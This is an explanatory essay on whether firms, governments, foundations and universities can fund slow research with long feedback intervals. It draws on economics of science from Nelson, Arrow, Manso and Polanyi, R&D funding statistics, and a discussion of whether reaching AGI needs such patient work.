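# Can civilisation sustain long research that brings no short-term reward?

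## What the question means and who pays for research

Research and development (R&D) is work that aims to gain new knowledge and to turn knowledge into products and methods. Much of it produces results within a few years, such as a paper, a patent or a faster chip. Some of it takes decades, and part of that slow work brings the people who do it little money, credit or career advancement along the way. Economists and sociologists of science have long asked whether firms, governments, foundations and individuals can keep such work going. The question also matters for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, because AI researchers disagree about how much slow, unrewarded work is still needed to build it.

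### Following the gradient

Imagine a biologist who runs a small university laboratory. Every January she picks the project most likely to bring the next paper or grant. (At a drug company she would pick the one most likely to bring the next sale.) Each choice makes sense, since papers win grants and grants pay her assistants. One idea on her list would take six years and give her nothing to publish before the end. She never rejects it, but it comes second every January, and after twenty years she has still not begun it.

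The biologist is following a *short-term incentive gradient*, the pull towards whichever next step brings the most money, credit or career advancement soon. In mathematics, a gradient gives the direction of steepest climb. A walker in fog who always steps that way will reach the top of some hill, though perhaps a low one. In *How Economics Shapes Science*, the economist Paula Stephan (2012) similarly describes picking a topic, or deciding whether to stay in a familiar area, as a bet on tenure, a prize or a rise in salary, with the risk of getting none of them.

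A project can last many years without making its researchers wait long for a reward. The *feedback interval* is the time between rewarded signs of progress. A twenty-year project to build a telescope has a short feedback interval if it reaches a milestone each year that releases the next payment and gives the team something to publish. Researchers who spend five years on a proof may wait longer for a reward, because they have nothing to publish until the proof is complete and correct. *Long-horizon research*, whose main result comes many years after the work begins, is therefore hard to sustain mainly when the feedback interval is also long.

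A funder can sometimes shorten the wait for a reward by paying for partial progress, but only if someone can tell partway through whether the work is on course. Telescope builders can inspect a mirror, but a mathematician with half a proof may not know whether they have most of a theorem or nothing.

Money is only one of the rewards. Stephan sorts scientists' motives into puzzle (the pleasure of finding things out), ribbon (peers' recognition for being first) and gold (pay). Every astronomer interviewed for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) named curiosity as the motive. *The Price of Silence* reports a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, who compared industry jobs that let them publish with jobs that did not. Some would have given up publishing without extra pay. Others wanted more pay in return, and those who valued publishing as a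 way to advance knowledge wanted more than those who valued it mainly for getting jobs.

Research with no short-term reward hardly exists. Someone who works on a puzzle for ten years out of curiosity gets some reward every day, and for someone convinced that the work matters, that conviction may be the only reward they need. Projects differ in which rewards they bring, when those rewards arrive, and whether they are enough. Curiosity is rewarding immediately, but it does not fund a laboratory or an assistant. Recognition comes after the discovery and mostly goes to whoever gets there first. Curiosity is not quite independent of outside incentives either. One of the younger astronomers said that the choice of what to study also depended on how other people would see it.

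### Starting, continuing and succeeding

"Sustain" can mean starting such research, keeping it going, or getting results from it. Each can happen without the next. When a government founds an institute, it shows that it can start research, but this gives little indication of the institute's budget fifteen years later. A field can also last for generations, with its own journals and professorships, without making progress on the problem its founders set.

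Long research projects can fail to start even when nobody rejects them. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen describes a loop that causes this among people who work on the dangers of AI. Most of them expect AGI soon, so they expect no funding for projects that would take decades to help, and do not propose them. Funders then see no good slow projects and continue to fund none. He adds that this would be a mistake even if the shared forecast were right. Each funder backs the few projects at the top of the same list, so a project that would help in thirty years but not in ten gets nothing, though a sensible division of the total funding would give it something.

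Because the question is about civilisation as a whole, the typical funder does not have to be patient. A single stubborn patron anywhere in the world is enough for a project that needs one salary and a desk. But very few funders could support a project that needs a billion dollars a year, so the terms they set matter a great deal.

### How much money there is

The latest American figures are in *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, published in 2026 by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal office that counts research spending. The total for 2024 was about $993 billion, an estimate that NCSES expects to revise. In 2023, experimental development, the work of turning knowledge into products and processes, took 67% of the money. Applied research, which aims at a particular practical use, took 19%. Basic research took 15%, or $138 billion. The AAU,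 an association of American research universities, defines basic research as work that seeks fundamental knowledge without an immediate practical application in mind.

Basic research made up 9% of US R&D spending in 1953. According to yearly totals from NCSES, its share was almost 19% in both 2003 and 2010, but below 15% in 2024. Spending on basic research nearly doubled between 2010 and 2024, from $76 billion to $145 billion before adjusting for inflation, but spending on development grew faster.

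Business paid for 75% of all American R&D in 2024 and the federal government for 19%, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). The federal government was the larger funder of basic research. It paid for about $58.8 billion, or 40.6%, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. Business paid for 34%.

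The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles their statistics, estimates that world R&D spending may have reached $3.8 trillion in 2024. The National Science Board puts it at $3.48 trillion, counting OECD members and the other economies it had data for. Within the OECD area, R&D spending came to 2.7% of economic output, and businesses did 73% of the R&D, up from 67% in 2010.

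Government research budgets in the OECD area fell by 4.1% after inflation in 2024. In the nine countries that had reported 2025 figures by March 2026, combined budgets fell by more than 5%, with the United States down 7.9%. *R&D Investment Slowing in OECD Countries* (2025), a report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, attributes the decline to debt and inflation, which it says have led policymakers to prefer measures that bring quick results. That may be right, but the OECD figures also fit a change of priorities, since defence research budgets rose in 2024 while those for energy and the environment fell by 8%.

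None of these series classifies funding by how long researchers wait for feedback. Basic research is a poor proxy for long waits, because much of it yields a paper every year, while some development work takes a very long time to produce anything that can be sold. The National Science Board says the effects of basic research may not appear for many years, which makes its returns hard to assess, but these are effects on the economy, which often come decades apart from the researcher's reward. Each funder's terms are a better guide to how long researchers can go without showing results.

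### What each payer asks for

Firms want research to bring profit that they can collect themselves. Economists use the term *appropriability* for the share of a discovery's value that whoever paid for it can capture. It is high for a patented drug and close to zero for a theorem, and the economic argument that markets underfund basic science starts from this difference. The AAU gives the same reason for why private money favours applied research and development, where the path to a return is clearer. By the National Science Board's count, only 6% of the R&D that American businesses carried out in 2023 was basic. Businesses also keep 99% of the R&D money they provide within the business sector. Their R&D budget is so large, however, that the business share of basic research still came to roughly $49 billion in 2024.

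Venture capital is money that investors put into young companies in return for shares, hoping that a few great successes will cover many failures. The investors collect when a company lists on a stock exchange or another firm buys it, so they can accept years without profit as long as the company looks more valuable each time it has to raise money. This need to show growth gives even a firm with no product a feedback interval. Venture funding also fluctuates, with worldwide investment at $694 billion in 2021 and $354 billion in 2024, according to the National Science Board. Software firms took between 44% and 59% of the American total in every year from 2013 to 2024.

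Governments fund research to improve health, strengthen defence or grow the economy, and they want to be able to show that they chose projects fairly. Half of the money that the American government committed to R&D in the 2024 budget year went through the Department of Defense. Across all departments, 49% was for development and 24% for basic research, so public funders do not always support work that takes a long time to produce benefits. University scientists mostly get government money through research grants, each a fixed sum for a fixed number of years. Unlike an ordinary buyer, the funder pays in advance for results that no contract could specify. Applicants compete, and the funder usually decides by peer review, in which other scientists in the field judge the proposals. Journals also use peer review to choose papers.

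Research grants are usually short. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) looked at grants to the 150 American universities and colleges with the most research money. The median grant was $300,000 over three years. They also mapped about 222,000 grants from 2000 to 2012, leaving out any above $2 million or longer than ten years. Grants of more than six years were exceptionally rare. A scientist funding a twenty-year project with three-year grants would have to win seven in a row. Reviewers of each new application can ask what the last grant produced, even though nobody requires the project to be finished in three years.

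Foundations ask that the work fit their donor's purpose. Because they answer to trustees rather than voters or shareholders, they are freer than most funders to wait for results. They also give more than their reputation as a supplement to public money suggests. The Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* estimates that philanthropy paid for $27.0 billion, or 21%, of the basic and applied research at American universities and nonprofit institutes in 2024, while the federal government paid for $63.3 billion, or half.

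Universities pay for research through salaries. According to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds*, they put $30.2 billion of their own funds into research in the 2024 budget year, about a quarter of all the R&D they did. In return they want teaching and a good reputation. They also want a record of publications before they grant tenure, which is a permanent post offered after a trial of several years. A professor with tenure can be dismissed only for serious cause. *Socioeconomic driving forces of scientific research* (2018) divides scientists' pay into a part that depends on making a discovery first and a part that doesn't.

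For a tenured professor, the fixed part works as *protected funding*, money committed for years without requiring early results. It pays for little beyond the professor's own time. A mathematician can do a good deal with that, but the biologist with the six-year idea would still need someone to pay for assistants and equipment.

### Why the answer matters for AGI

Today's leading AI products are built on large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous quantities of text. Companies have improved these models largely by *scaling*, which means using more computing power, more data and bigger models with broadly the same method. This research brings results quickly, because a larger model takes months to train and the company can sell access to it soon afterwards.

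A *new paradigm* would be a basic method of building AI that differs from today's LLMs. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, lists the main steps that led to present systems, from neural networks in the 1950s, through modern deep learning around 2010 and the transformer design behind LLMs in 2017, to models that reason step by step in 2024. Someone who says that AGI needs a new paradigm might mean a change as small as step-by-step reasoning or as large as deep learning. Alexander expects the leading companies to avoid the risk of new paradigms as long as scaling keeps working. If it stopped working, he thinks they would try the proposals they already have and lose only a few months.

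If scaling is enough, or nearly enough, pursuing short-term rewards will lead to AGI without anyone having to be patient, but the work will still need funding. Tsvi's opponent in the written debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* puts the chance of AGI within about five years above one half, but grants that the fast pace depends on investors continuing to fund ever larger training runs. If investors lost confidence, AI companies would have to rely on what their current products earn.

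Tsvi thinks that AGI probably needs several new ideas that most researchers would never have in a lifetime, and that such ideas come out of "deep context and long struggle". He thinks extra staff would help little because the insights have to come one after another. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* writes that believers founded these companies "in defiance of profit-maximization gradients", and that business left to itself might have taken a few decades longer. Tsvi calls it "largely a social question" how many people will be doing original AGI research in fifteen years, and the number affects when AGI comes. If he is right about the ideas, AGI will arrive only if someone keeps paying people to look for them through years without results.

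## The view that markets and careers underfund slow research

The case for pessimism begins with the economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, who concluded that firms competing for profit would do less research than society should want. Nelson made the argument in "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959), and Arrow gave it a more general form in "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962). Later writers added that scientists' careers can cause the same shortage in universities, where nobody has to make a profit.

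### Why firms stop short

Nelson based his argument on the fact that nobody can say in advance where a basic discovery will prove useful. A company with one product can use only the findings that happen to bear on it, so he expected firms with many products to be the most likely to pay for basic research. Du Pont let Wallace Carothers study long-chain molecules with no practical aim, on the view that almost any breakthrough in chemistry would be worth something to a firm that sold so many chemicals. His work led to nylon. Nelson also thought that delay was an obstacle in itself, since a firm worried about surviving the next few years puts little value on income that arrives much later.

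Arrow began with risk. In an ideal economy people could insure against anything, so no worthwhile project would go unfunded because its backers couldn't bear a loss. Real insurers won't cover research, because a company that was paid whenever a new product failed would have less reason to make it work, and the insurer couldn't tell bad luck from poor effort. Arrow compares this to insuring a building for more than it is worth, which gives the owner a reason to burn it down. A large corporation can partly insure itself by running many projects at once, each small relative to its income. Arrow thought this an imperfect solution, and it doesn't help with a project big enough to bankrupt the firm.

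Discoveries are also hard to charge for, which is the problem of appropriability. Arrow imagines someone who finds, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who later uses the metal in a furnace benefits from the tests, and so does every researcher who tries a related metal because of them. Patent law would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle" for the discoverer to collect a fee from all these people. Selling the information privately is awkward too, because buyers can't judge its worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay.

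Even a perfect patent would leave a problem, because knowledge costs so little to share. Once someone has run the heat tests, society does best if everybody can use the result for free, but then whoever ran the tests can't recover their cost. If the owner charges, fewer people use the discovery than should. Arrow expected these problems to be worst for basic research, because its only customers are other researchers and its value to them is even harder to predict than the value of a new manufacturing process.

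He also found, tentatively, a bias against major inventions. Suppose a competitive industry makes a product at a cost of 60 and sells it for 60. An inventor whose process lowers the cost to 50 can charge a royalty of 10, which leaves the price at 60 and gives the inventor the whole gain. If the process instead lowers the cost to almost nothing, the inventor may earn most by charging a royalty of 50, because the lower price attracts more buyers. Customers then get part of the gain, so the inventor's reward falls short of the invention's full benefit. People usually justify very long projects by the prospect of such drastic improvements.

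Arrow concluded that the government, or some other body that doesn't have to make a profit, would need to pay for research. He added that such a body would still have to decide how much to spend and how to keep researchers efficient. He also passed on a warning from C. J. Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, that governments too are biased against risky inventions.

Nelson still agreed with most of his argument when he reread it almost fifty years later. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), he corrects one assumption, that nobody could patent the findings of basic science. American courts have allowed patents on purified proteins and isolated genes. Such patents let funders capture more of a finding's value, which gives them more reason to pay for the research. But Nelson thinks the patents do harm, because their owners can shut rivals out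 of the next round of research, and progress depends on many people trying competing ideas. If he is right, a firm might start a long project because it can get a stronger patent, and then use that patent to prevent anyone else from building on the work.

### How long a payer can wait

Nelson and Arrow were mainly concerned with how much research firms do. A simple calculation shows what their argument implies about how long firms will wait. A firm that can earn 10% a year elsewhere will treat 110 next year as worth 100 today, and this 10% is its discount rate. Imagine a project that costs 100 now and is certain to pay 1,000 in a single sum after T years. The firm breaks even if its 100, growing at the discount rate, would have reached the same amount by then. Solving for T gives the longest wait it can accept:

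T = ln(V/C) / ln(1 + r)

Here C is the cost, V is the part of the payoff that the payer captures, r is the yearly discount rate and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Discount rate | Longest wait if the payer captures all 1,000 | Longest wait if the payer captures 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 78 years | 23 years |
| 10% | 24 years | 7 years |
| 15% | 16 years | 5 years |

At 10% a year, a funder who keeps only a fifth of the value must therefore receive the payoff within about seven years to break even, even though the project returns ten times its cost. Each halving of the funder's share shortens that limit by about seven years. Halving the chance of success has the same effect for a funder who cares only about the average result. If the project has an even chance of paying its funder 200 and otherwise pays nothing, the funder breaks even on average only if the payoff is immediate.

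Firms may keep much less than a fifth of the value of their research and development. *R&D is a Huge Externality, So Why Do Markets Do So Much of it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts their share at about 2%. A firm that kept 2% would turn down a project costing 100 unless it was worth 5,000 to society, even if the payoff came the next day. If the payoff came after 24 years, the project would have to be worth nearly 50,000. But averages are a poor guide, since the maker of a patented drug keeps far more of its value than someone who proves a theorem.

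A high discount rate does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. If society also had other uses for the money that returned 10% a year, a firm would be right to reject a project that paid 1,000 in thirty years. The pessimists' argument holds only if society's discount rate is lower than the firm's. One reason to think it is lower is Arrow's view that governments can bear risk better than firms. The difference between the two rates matters a great deal over long periods. A payment of 1,000 in fifty years is worth 228 today at 3%, more than twice what the project cost, but less than 9 at 10%.

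Owners also have good reason to care about research that will pay off after they retire because, as the same post points out, they can sell their company at a price that reflects its prospects. A politician about to leave office has nothing comparable to sell. An owner's ability to sell seems to me the best objection to treating delay as a problem in its own right, and it works well for a discovery that the firm will be able to patent. It works less well for research that nobody can judge partway through, since a buyer who can't value finished information without seeing it will have even more trouble valuing half a discovery.

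The formula also needs a figure for V, but nobody has one for much slow research. Nelson later wrote that neither he nor Arrow had fully seen this problem. In many cases the people involved never imagined the path that events took, so they could hardly have given it a probability. A patient government can wait longer than a firm, but it doesn't know any better which projects are worth waiting for.

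### How careers could have the same effect

University scientists do not sell their discoveries, so the argument about markets does little to explain what they choose to work on. Nelson came to think that economists who explained universities merely as a response to market failure had left out most of what mattered, including how scientists deal with one another. In *Toward a New Economics of Science*, Dasgupta and David (1994) tried to fill this gap by studying the rule of priority, which credits a discovery to whoever announces it first.

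Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996), in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, explain why science rewards success rather than effort. Nobody can observe how hard a scientist works, so people could claim a reward for effort they hadn't made, but other scientists can check a published discovery. Second prizes are hard to award because a loser could copy the winner's result and claim to have reached it independently. A scientist who fails at a very hard problem may get sympathy but no admiration. Rewarding only success would put the whole risk of failure on scientists, so they also get a salary, usually for teaching.

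Even scientists on a salary have reason to prefer short projects. Suppose a scientist spends ten years on five two-year projects, each with an even chance of success. She has a 97% chance of at least one discovery. If she spends the ten years on a single project with the same odds, her chance is 50%, and for most of that time a hiring committee can't tell her from someone who is idle. The long project may be worth more to science on average than the five short ones together, but her career depends on whether hers succeeds. Rivals also have ten years to make the discovery before she does.

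In practice, scientists who are beaten to a discovery still get some credit. Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine from Northwestern University's business school, reports on a study by Hill and Stein of more than 1,600 races to work out the structure of a biological molecule. Scientists who came second were only 2.6% less likely to publish, and their papers received 21% fewer citations over five years. The risk of being beaten is therefore a weaker deterrent than the pure theory implies, at least in that field. The result is less reassuring for researchers who may find nothing in ten years.

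Scientists could in principle correct the problem by giving much larger rewards for major discoveries, but Gross (2024) explains why they might not want to. Rewards large enough to draw people into the riskiest projects would also make scientists' livelihoods much less secure. A planner who cared only about discoveries would accept that insecurity. But scientists largely set their own rules, and the rules they will accept give them too little reason to take the risks that would advance science fastest. On this account, the shortage of risky work isn't the result of a mistake, and scientists would resist attempts to correct it.

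Dasgupta and David were more hopeful than the people who now use their argument. They concluded that, given the funding society is willing to provide, the customs of open science serve the long-run growth of knowledge well, though they direct effort imperfectly. They worried that the arrangement might prove more fragile than people assume if that funding fell.

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath described a process that doesn't require scientists to respond to incentives. In "The Natural Selection of Bad Science" (2016), they simulated a population of laboratories that differed in how much effort they usually put into each study. More effort meant fewer false positives but also fewer studies. In each round, the laboratories tested hypotheses, most of them false, and earned credit for publishing positive results. Then an old laboratory closed, and a new one copied the methods of a highly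 productive laboratory, with small random changes.

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, careful laboratories produced less, so they left fewer successors. Over many rounds, effort fell towards the lowest level the model allowed and false findings made up a growing share of published findings, although no laboratory cheated or planned anything. Letting laboratories repeat one another's studies, and penalising those whose findings failed to replicate, slowed the decline but did not stop it.

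The simulation dealt with careless work, and its laboratories could not choose long projects, so applying the argument to slow research requires a further, fairly small inference. A professor who spends eight years on one problem publishes few papers and trains few students. Faster professors train more students, who fill the vacant posts and keep picking problems that yield a paper within a year. This could happen even if every professor loved hard problems. It depends on students learning their supervisors' taste in problems and on committees preferring a long list of papers. If committees valued one great discovery above forty small ones, selection could favour patient researchers.

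### Why nobody fixes it alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that a system can stay bad for everyone, even if many people see the problem, when nobody gains by being the only one to leave it. Scientists want papers in prestigious journals because these impress hiring committees and funders, who look for such papers because strong scientists publish there. A young scientist who turns to slow problems on her own will probably lose her job to someone who didn't. A funder who backs her for five years can't make the next committee value her work. They might all prefer a different system, but none can bring it about by acting first. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium. The loop that Tsvi describes, in which researchers don't propose slow projects because funders don't support them, is an example.

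The argument applies to anything a system fails to reward, not only long research. Yudkowsky's best-known example would have taken very little time to study. The standard light box had not cured his partner's winter depression, and he could find no trial of much stronger light, so he filled their home with bulbs. The argument's breadth is also a weakness. It can be used to explain why almost any arrangement persists, so someone still has to show separately that the arrangement is bad. It also applies only to people who need one another's approval, so it does not cover a single stubborn patron.

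Donald Braben, a British physicist who ran a research funding programme at the oil company BP in the 1980s, claims in *Scientific Freedom* (2008) and other writings that before about 1970 academics could usually get modest sums for research with no conditions attached, and that this money has since largely vanished. Competitive grants decided by peer review have mostly replaced it. Braben thinks the older system made possible many of the great unexpected discoveries of the twentieth century, and that reviewers would have rated proposals for them poorly.

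If he is right, the shortage of patience in universities is fairly recent, and governments could reverse it. Myers and Tham found that three-year grants were typical, which fits his picture of the present but is not evidence about 1960. It is also hard to tell whether great discoveries have become rarer since 1970, because scientists often take decades to recognise one.

### Too little does not mean none

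Sceptics of this view also cite the history of public funding. The Cato Institute (2020), an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that war pushed the British and American governments into funding science. Vannevar Bush, who had run American defence research during the Second World War, feared that peace would scatter the scientists he had recruited, so in 1945 he urged the government to keep funding research. According to the institute, he took his reasoning from Francis Bacon, who had argued in 1605 that no individual could capture the full benefits of pure science. If governments came to fund science because of war, their funding is not evidence that private money had fallen short, though Bush's motives have no bearing on whether the reasoning was sound.

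Private money certainly existed. As Arora, Belenzon and colleagues note in *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, some American firms began to invest in basic research between the two world wars. This is compatible with Nelson's argument, and he even used the existence of such research to support it. A firm keeps adding research until the last dollar only just pays for itself. If that dollar also benefits other people, society would gain from another one. So the fact that firms do some basic research suggests that there should be more of it. (Nelson cautioned that this holds only if a dollar of basic research does as much good in a public laboratory as in a private one.)

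Firms can therefore still do a good deal of slow research despite the market failure, though they will do too little. In the example above, a firm that discounts at 10% and keeps a fifth of the value will still wait 24 years for a project that costs 100 if it is worth about 5,000 to society. Some slow projects will be worth enough to justify the wait. Investors who expect AGI to be worth trillions of dollars could accept a long wait and a small chance of success. The economic argument is strongest for research whose value is moderate or impossible to foresee.

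The claim that markets and careers fund too little slow research is hard to refute because almost any amount of research is consistent with it. The stronger claim that civilisation cannot sustain such research is much easier to refute, because a few programmes that went decades without early rewards would be enough. Testing the milder claim about firms would require comparing projects with equally good patent protection but different waiting times, as a study of cancer trials attempts to do. If firms took on the slow projects as readily as the quick ones, discounting would not be the obstacle that the formula suggests. Finding that public money for slow research mostly displaced private money would also count against the view.

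The best test of the claim about careers would be to give scientists secure jobs and long funding and see what they work on. If they chose the same short projects as before, career rewards were not the reason they had avoided long ones. Universities' old accounts could show whether unconditional money was ever as common as Braben remembers. The extension of Smaldino and McElreath's argument would fail if professors who publish slowly placed as many of their students in permanent posts as those who publish fast.

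## The view that protected institutions can sustain it

Researchers chase short-term rewards largely because of how societies pay them, so a society could pay some of them differently. The best-known advocates of this disagreed about who should provide the money and who should choose the scientists, but they all thought it a mistake to demand that basic research produce useful results on a schedule.

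### Freedom, steady money and the judgement of peers

In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, the American educator Flexner (1939) recalls asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful scientist in the world. Eastman chose Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi had been inevitable. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory behind radio waves in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz had detected the waves in 1887 and 1888. Neither had thought about practical use, and Marconi had only added the last technical detail. Someone funding Maxwell's work to get a radio would have waited more than twenty years just for evidence that the waves existed.

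Flexner concluded that universities and institutes should leave curious people alone. He admitted that this would free "some harmless cranks" and waste some money, but he thought all the waste in the history of bacteriology was trivial beside the benefits. His examples were nearly all successes, so they can't show how many cranks a society would have to support for each scientist like Maxwell. He also thought that a new scientific fact, like a symphony, needs no further justification, so his case didn't rest on practical benefits.

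By 1939 Flexner was putting the idea into practice at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which Louis Bamberger and his sister had founded. The Institute had permanent professors and visiting members who changed each year, and all of them could spend their time as they liked. When a Harvard professor asked about his duties, Flexner told him he had "no duties—only opportunities". Flexner judged people before they arrived and meant to keep the Institute small. Supporting mathematicians this way was fairly cheap, and at first they worked as guests in a Princeton University building.

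Bush (1945), in *Science—the Endless Frontier*, wanted the American government to fund much more research through a new agency, which would cost about $10 million a year at first and perhaps $50 million after five years. He thought that basic research fared badly inside companies and most government departments because both are under constant pressure to produce something tangible. By his figures, industry's spending on research rose from $116 million to $240 million between 1930 and 1940, while that of universities and colleges rose only from $20 million to $31 million. He feared that industry would use up basic knowledge faster than universities could supply it.

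The agency would have stable funds and could commit them for five years or longer. It would run no laboratories, and the universities it paid would keep control of their staff and methods. People who understood research would manage the agency and answer to the President and Congress.

Bush accepted that nobody can predict what a particular investigation will find, but he was sure that some fraction of a large number would prove useful. Suppose that each project has a 5% chance of a major discovery. A scientist who spends her career on one project will probably fail. If projects succeed or fail independently, a funder that backs 45 has a 90% chance of at least one discovery. It should still expect about 43 failures. An agency with enough projects will have some successes to show Congress in most years, even if most of its scientists have none. Bush relied on this because he expected Congress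 to keep paying as it came to see the benefits.

The agency would still need a way to choose among scientists. Polanyi (1962), a chemist turned philosopher, thought in *The Republic of Science* that scientists already had one. He compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle with many helpers. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, hardly any will fit together. If they work in sight of one another, each can respond when another places a piece. A manager who directed every move would slow the group to the speed of one person.

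Scientists respond to one another in a similar way, by reading what others publish. None can judge all of science, but each can judge the fields next to their own, and these overlaps create a shared standard of merit. Polanyi wanted funders to follow that standard and support the ablest people, whatever their subject. He cited the University of Manchester, which had appointed four physicists in succession to the same chair, each from a different specialism that was uncommon at the time. He thought it would have done worse if it had worked from a list of neglected subjects. Committees of the Royal Society drew up such lists after the war, but universities largely ignored them.

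Polanyi also doubted that anyone could steer science towards practical benefits. In January 1945, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on the radio about technical uses of relativity. Neither could think of one, although the theory was forty years old and the first atomic bomb would explode within months.

This arrangement protects scientists from politicians and businesses, but it leaves them dependent on their peers. The helpers in the jigsaw can see at once whether a piece fits, but a scientist eight years into an unfinished project has given her colleagues nothing to respond to. If the project is unorthodox, they may never have approved of it. Polanyi conceded that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work for a time. He accepted this because he thought the same authority was needed to keep out cranks, whom Flexner had been willing to let in.

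### Why an employer might forgive failure

The economist Gustavo Manso showed in *Motivating Innovation* (2011) that long funding and tolerance of failure can suit even an employer who cares only about results. He studies the choice between *exploitation*, using an approach already known to work, and *exploration*, trying an untested one.

A simple example conveys the idea. A researcher works for two periods and wants as many successes as possible. A known method succeeds half the time, so by using it twice she can expect 1.0 successes. There is also a new method, which has a 0.35 probability of being one that always works. Otherwise it never works. If she tries it first and it works, she uses it again and has two successes. If it fails, she returns to the known method and can expect half a success. Her expected total is

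0.35 × 2 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.025

Exploring is therefore slightly better, although the new method is less likely than the known one to succeed at the first attempt.

Now suppose that a failure in the first period costs her the job. If she explores, she can expect 0.35 × 2 = 0.70 successes. With the known method, she can expect 0.5 in the first period and has an even chance of staying for the second, for a total of 0.75. She should now choose the known method, though neither method has changed.

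Exploring also loses its advantage if nobody tells her how the first attempt went, because she can't use the result to choose what to do in the second period. The best plan that includes the new method is then to try it once and go back to the known one.

| What happens after the first period | Expected successes if she tries the new method first | Expected successes with the known method |
|---|---|---|
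| She learns the result and may switch | 1.025 | 1.0 |
| A failure ends the job | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| She doesn't learn the result | 0.85 | 1.0 |

The difference in the first row is small partly because she has little time to benefit from a discovery. If she had ten periods instead of two and could not be dismissed, the new method would be worth trying if its chance of working were above one in eleven.

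Manso's model is mainly about pay, which the example leaves out. The employer can't see which method the researcher is using or whether she is working, so pay can depend only on the pattern of results. To encourage exploration, the employer should pay nothing extra for success in the first period, because success then is more likely with the known method. It should instead reward success in the second period, even if the first attempt failed, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

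For very risky methods, it can even make sense to pay for an early failure, because failing may be the best evidence that the researcher tried something new. In the example, however, the employer should forgive an early failure but not pay for it, because two successes in a row are better evidence. An explorer has a 65% chance of failing in the first period, against 50% for someone using the known method, so an early failure is 1.3 times as likely from an explorer. Two successes in a row are 1.4 times as likely (35% against 25%).

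Researchers also have to believe the promise. Manso found that an employer who can offer only one period's pay at a time will have to pay more to get people to explore, and sometimes can't get them to do it at all. A reward for early success favours the known method, and a reward for early failure encourages people to do nothing. He cites a team at Bank of America that tested new ideas in 25 branches. The bank gave the team a target failure rate of 30%, but in the first year only 10% of its experiments failed. The team's leader explained that the rest of the bank wouldn't accept the team if it failed too often.

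Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory and found that people explored more when they were rewarded for later success and not penalised for early failure. This supports the basic mechanism, though a laboratory experiment can't reproduce a ten-year wait. The model also assumes that the first attempt produces a clear result that can guide the researcher's next step, but long research may not produce such a result for years. The mathematician with half a proof is closer to the last row of the table, where the known method is the better choice even though nobody is threatening to dismiss her.

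### Choosing people

A funder who intends to forgive failure has to choose carefully whom to support. One approach is to fund people instead of projects, choosing scientists for their ability and letting them decide what to work on. The Rockefeller Foundation, a large American charity, often did this under the mathematician Warren Weaver, who ran its natural sciences division from 1932 to 1959.

*A postwar guide to winning a science grant* (Barany, 2018) describes a booklet of advice that Weaver wrote for new staff in 1946. He expected the foundation's officers to travel widely, get to know scientists at work and at home, and record their conversations in diaries. Most officers weren't experts in the fields they funded. Weaver thought choosing people from letters of recommendation was like buying from a catalogue. Extracts from the booklet on the blog Nintil show that he preferred officers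 to build close relationships with many shrewd scientists and keep asking them about promising young colleagues.

Weaver told his officers to support only candidates they had no doubts about, and to treat the decision like the question "Is this egg fresh?", where any hesitation means no.

Knowing people this well can partly make up for a lack of early results. An officer who has talked to a scientist every year for a decade has some idea whether she is still thinking hard, even if she has published nothing. But it takes a lot of time, so a funder can do it for only a few people.

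Weaver did not leave the choice of field entirely to scientists. The division had previously funded the best ideas across broad areas until the money ran out, according to FreakTakes' *Turning risk appetite into impact*, an article on the history of research funding. Weaver instead concentrated on using the tools of physical science to study living things. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, he first called the programme "vital essences", then "experimental biology", and coined the term "molecular biology" in 1938.

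FreakTakes counts 18 Nobel Prizes for molecular biology by 1965, 15 of which went to people the foundation had funded, on average about two decades before the prize. It is impressive that the officers often chose scientists so long before they won. The count is weaker evidence that the grants led to the prizes. A foundation that supported much of a small field would have funded most of its prizewinners even if its grants had no effect, and the count leaves out grantees who achieved little.

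Weaver's method also gave his officers' prejudices a great deal of influence. He assumed that women would leave science when they married, making their careers about half as long as men's, and he wanted a woman to have a considerably stronger case than a man. He also counted it against candidates if discrimination was likely to limit their influence, so the foundation reinforced that discrimination, as Barany points out. Weaver justified his interest in character with the story of a man who was probably the world's best expert on the genetics of oak trees, but who had neither students nor a job because he didn't wash and swore so violently that few people would work with him. A funder who chose this way would have been unlikely to support a difficult loner with one strange idea, though such a person may be just the sort to spend twenty years on it.

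### Telling patience from waste

However well a funder chooses, some of the scientists it protects will publish nothing for years. One of them may be close to a great result, while another is hopelessly stuck and a third has stopped trying. If the funder can't judge early results, it can't tell these scientists apart, so it doesn't know whether it is being patient or wasting its money. This is the main objection to protected research, and it applies most strongly to projects with long feedback intervals, which need protection most.

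In Manso's model, the threat of dismissal discourages idleness but also pushes researchers towards safe methods. It helps if the funder's main worry is that researchers will do nothing, but can hurt if the main worry is that they will be too cautious. A funder who hears nothing from its researchers may not know which problem it has.

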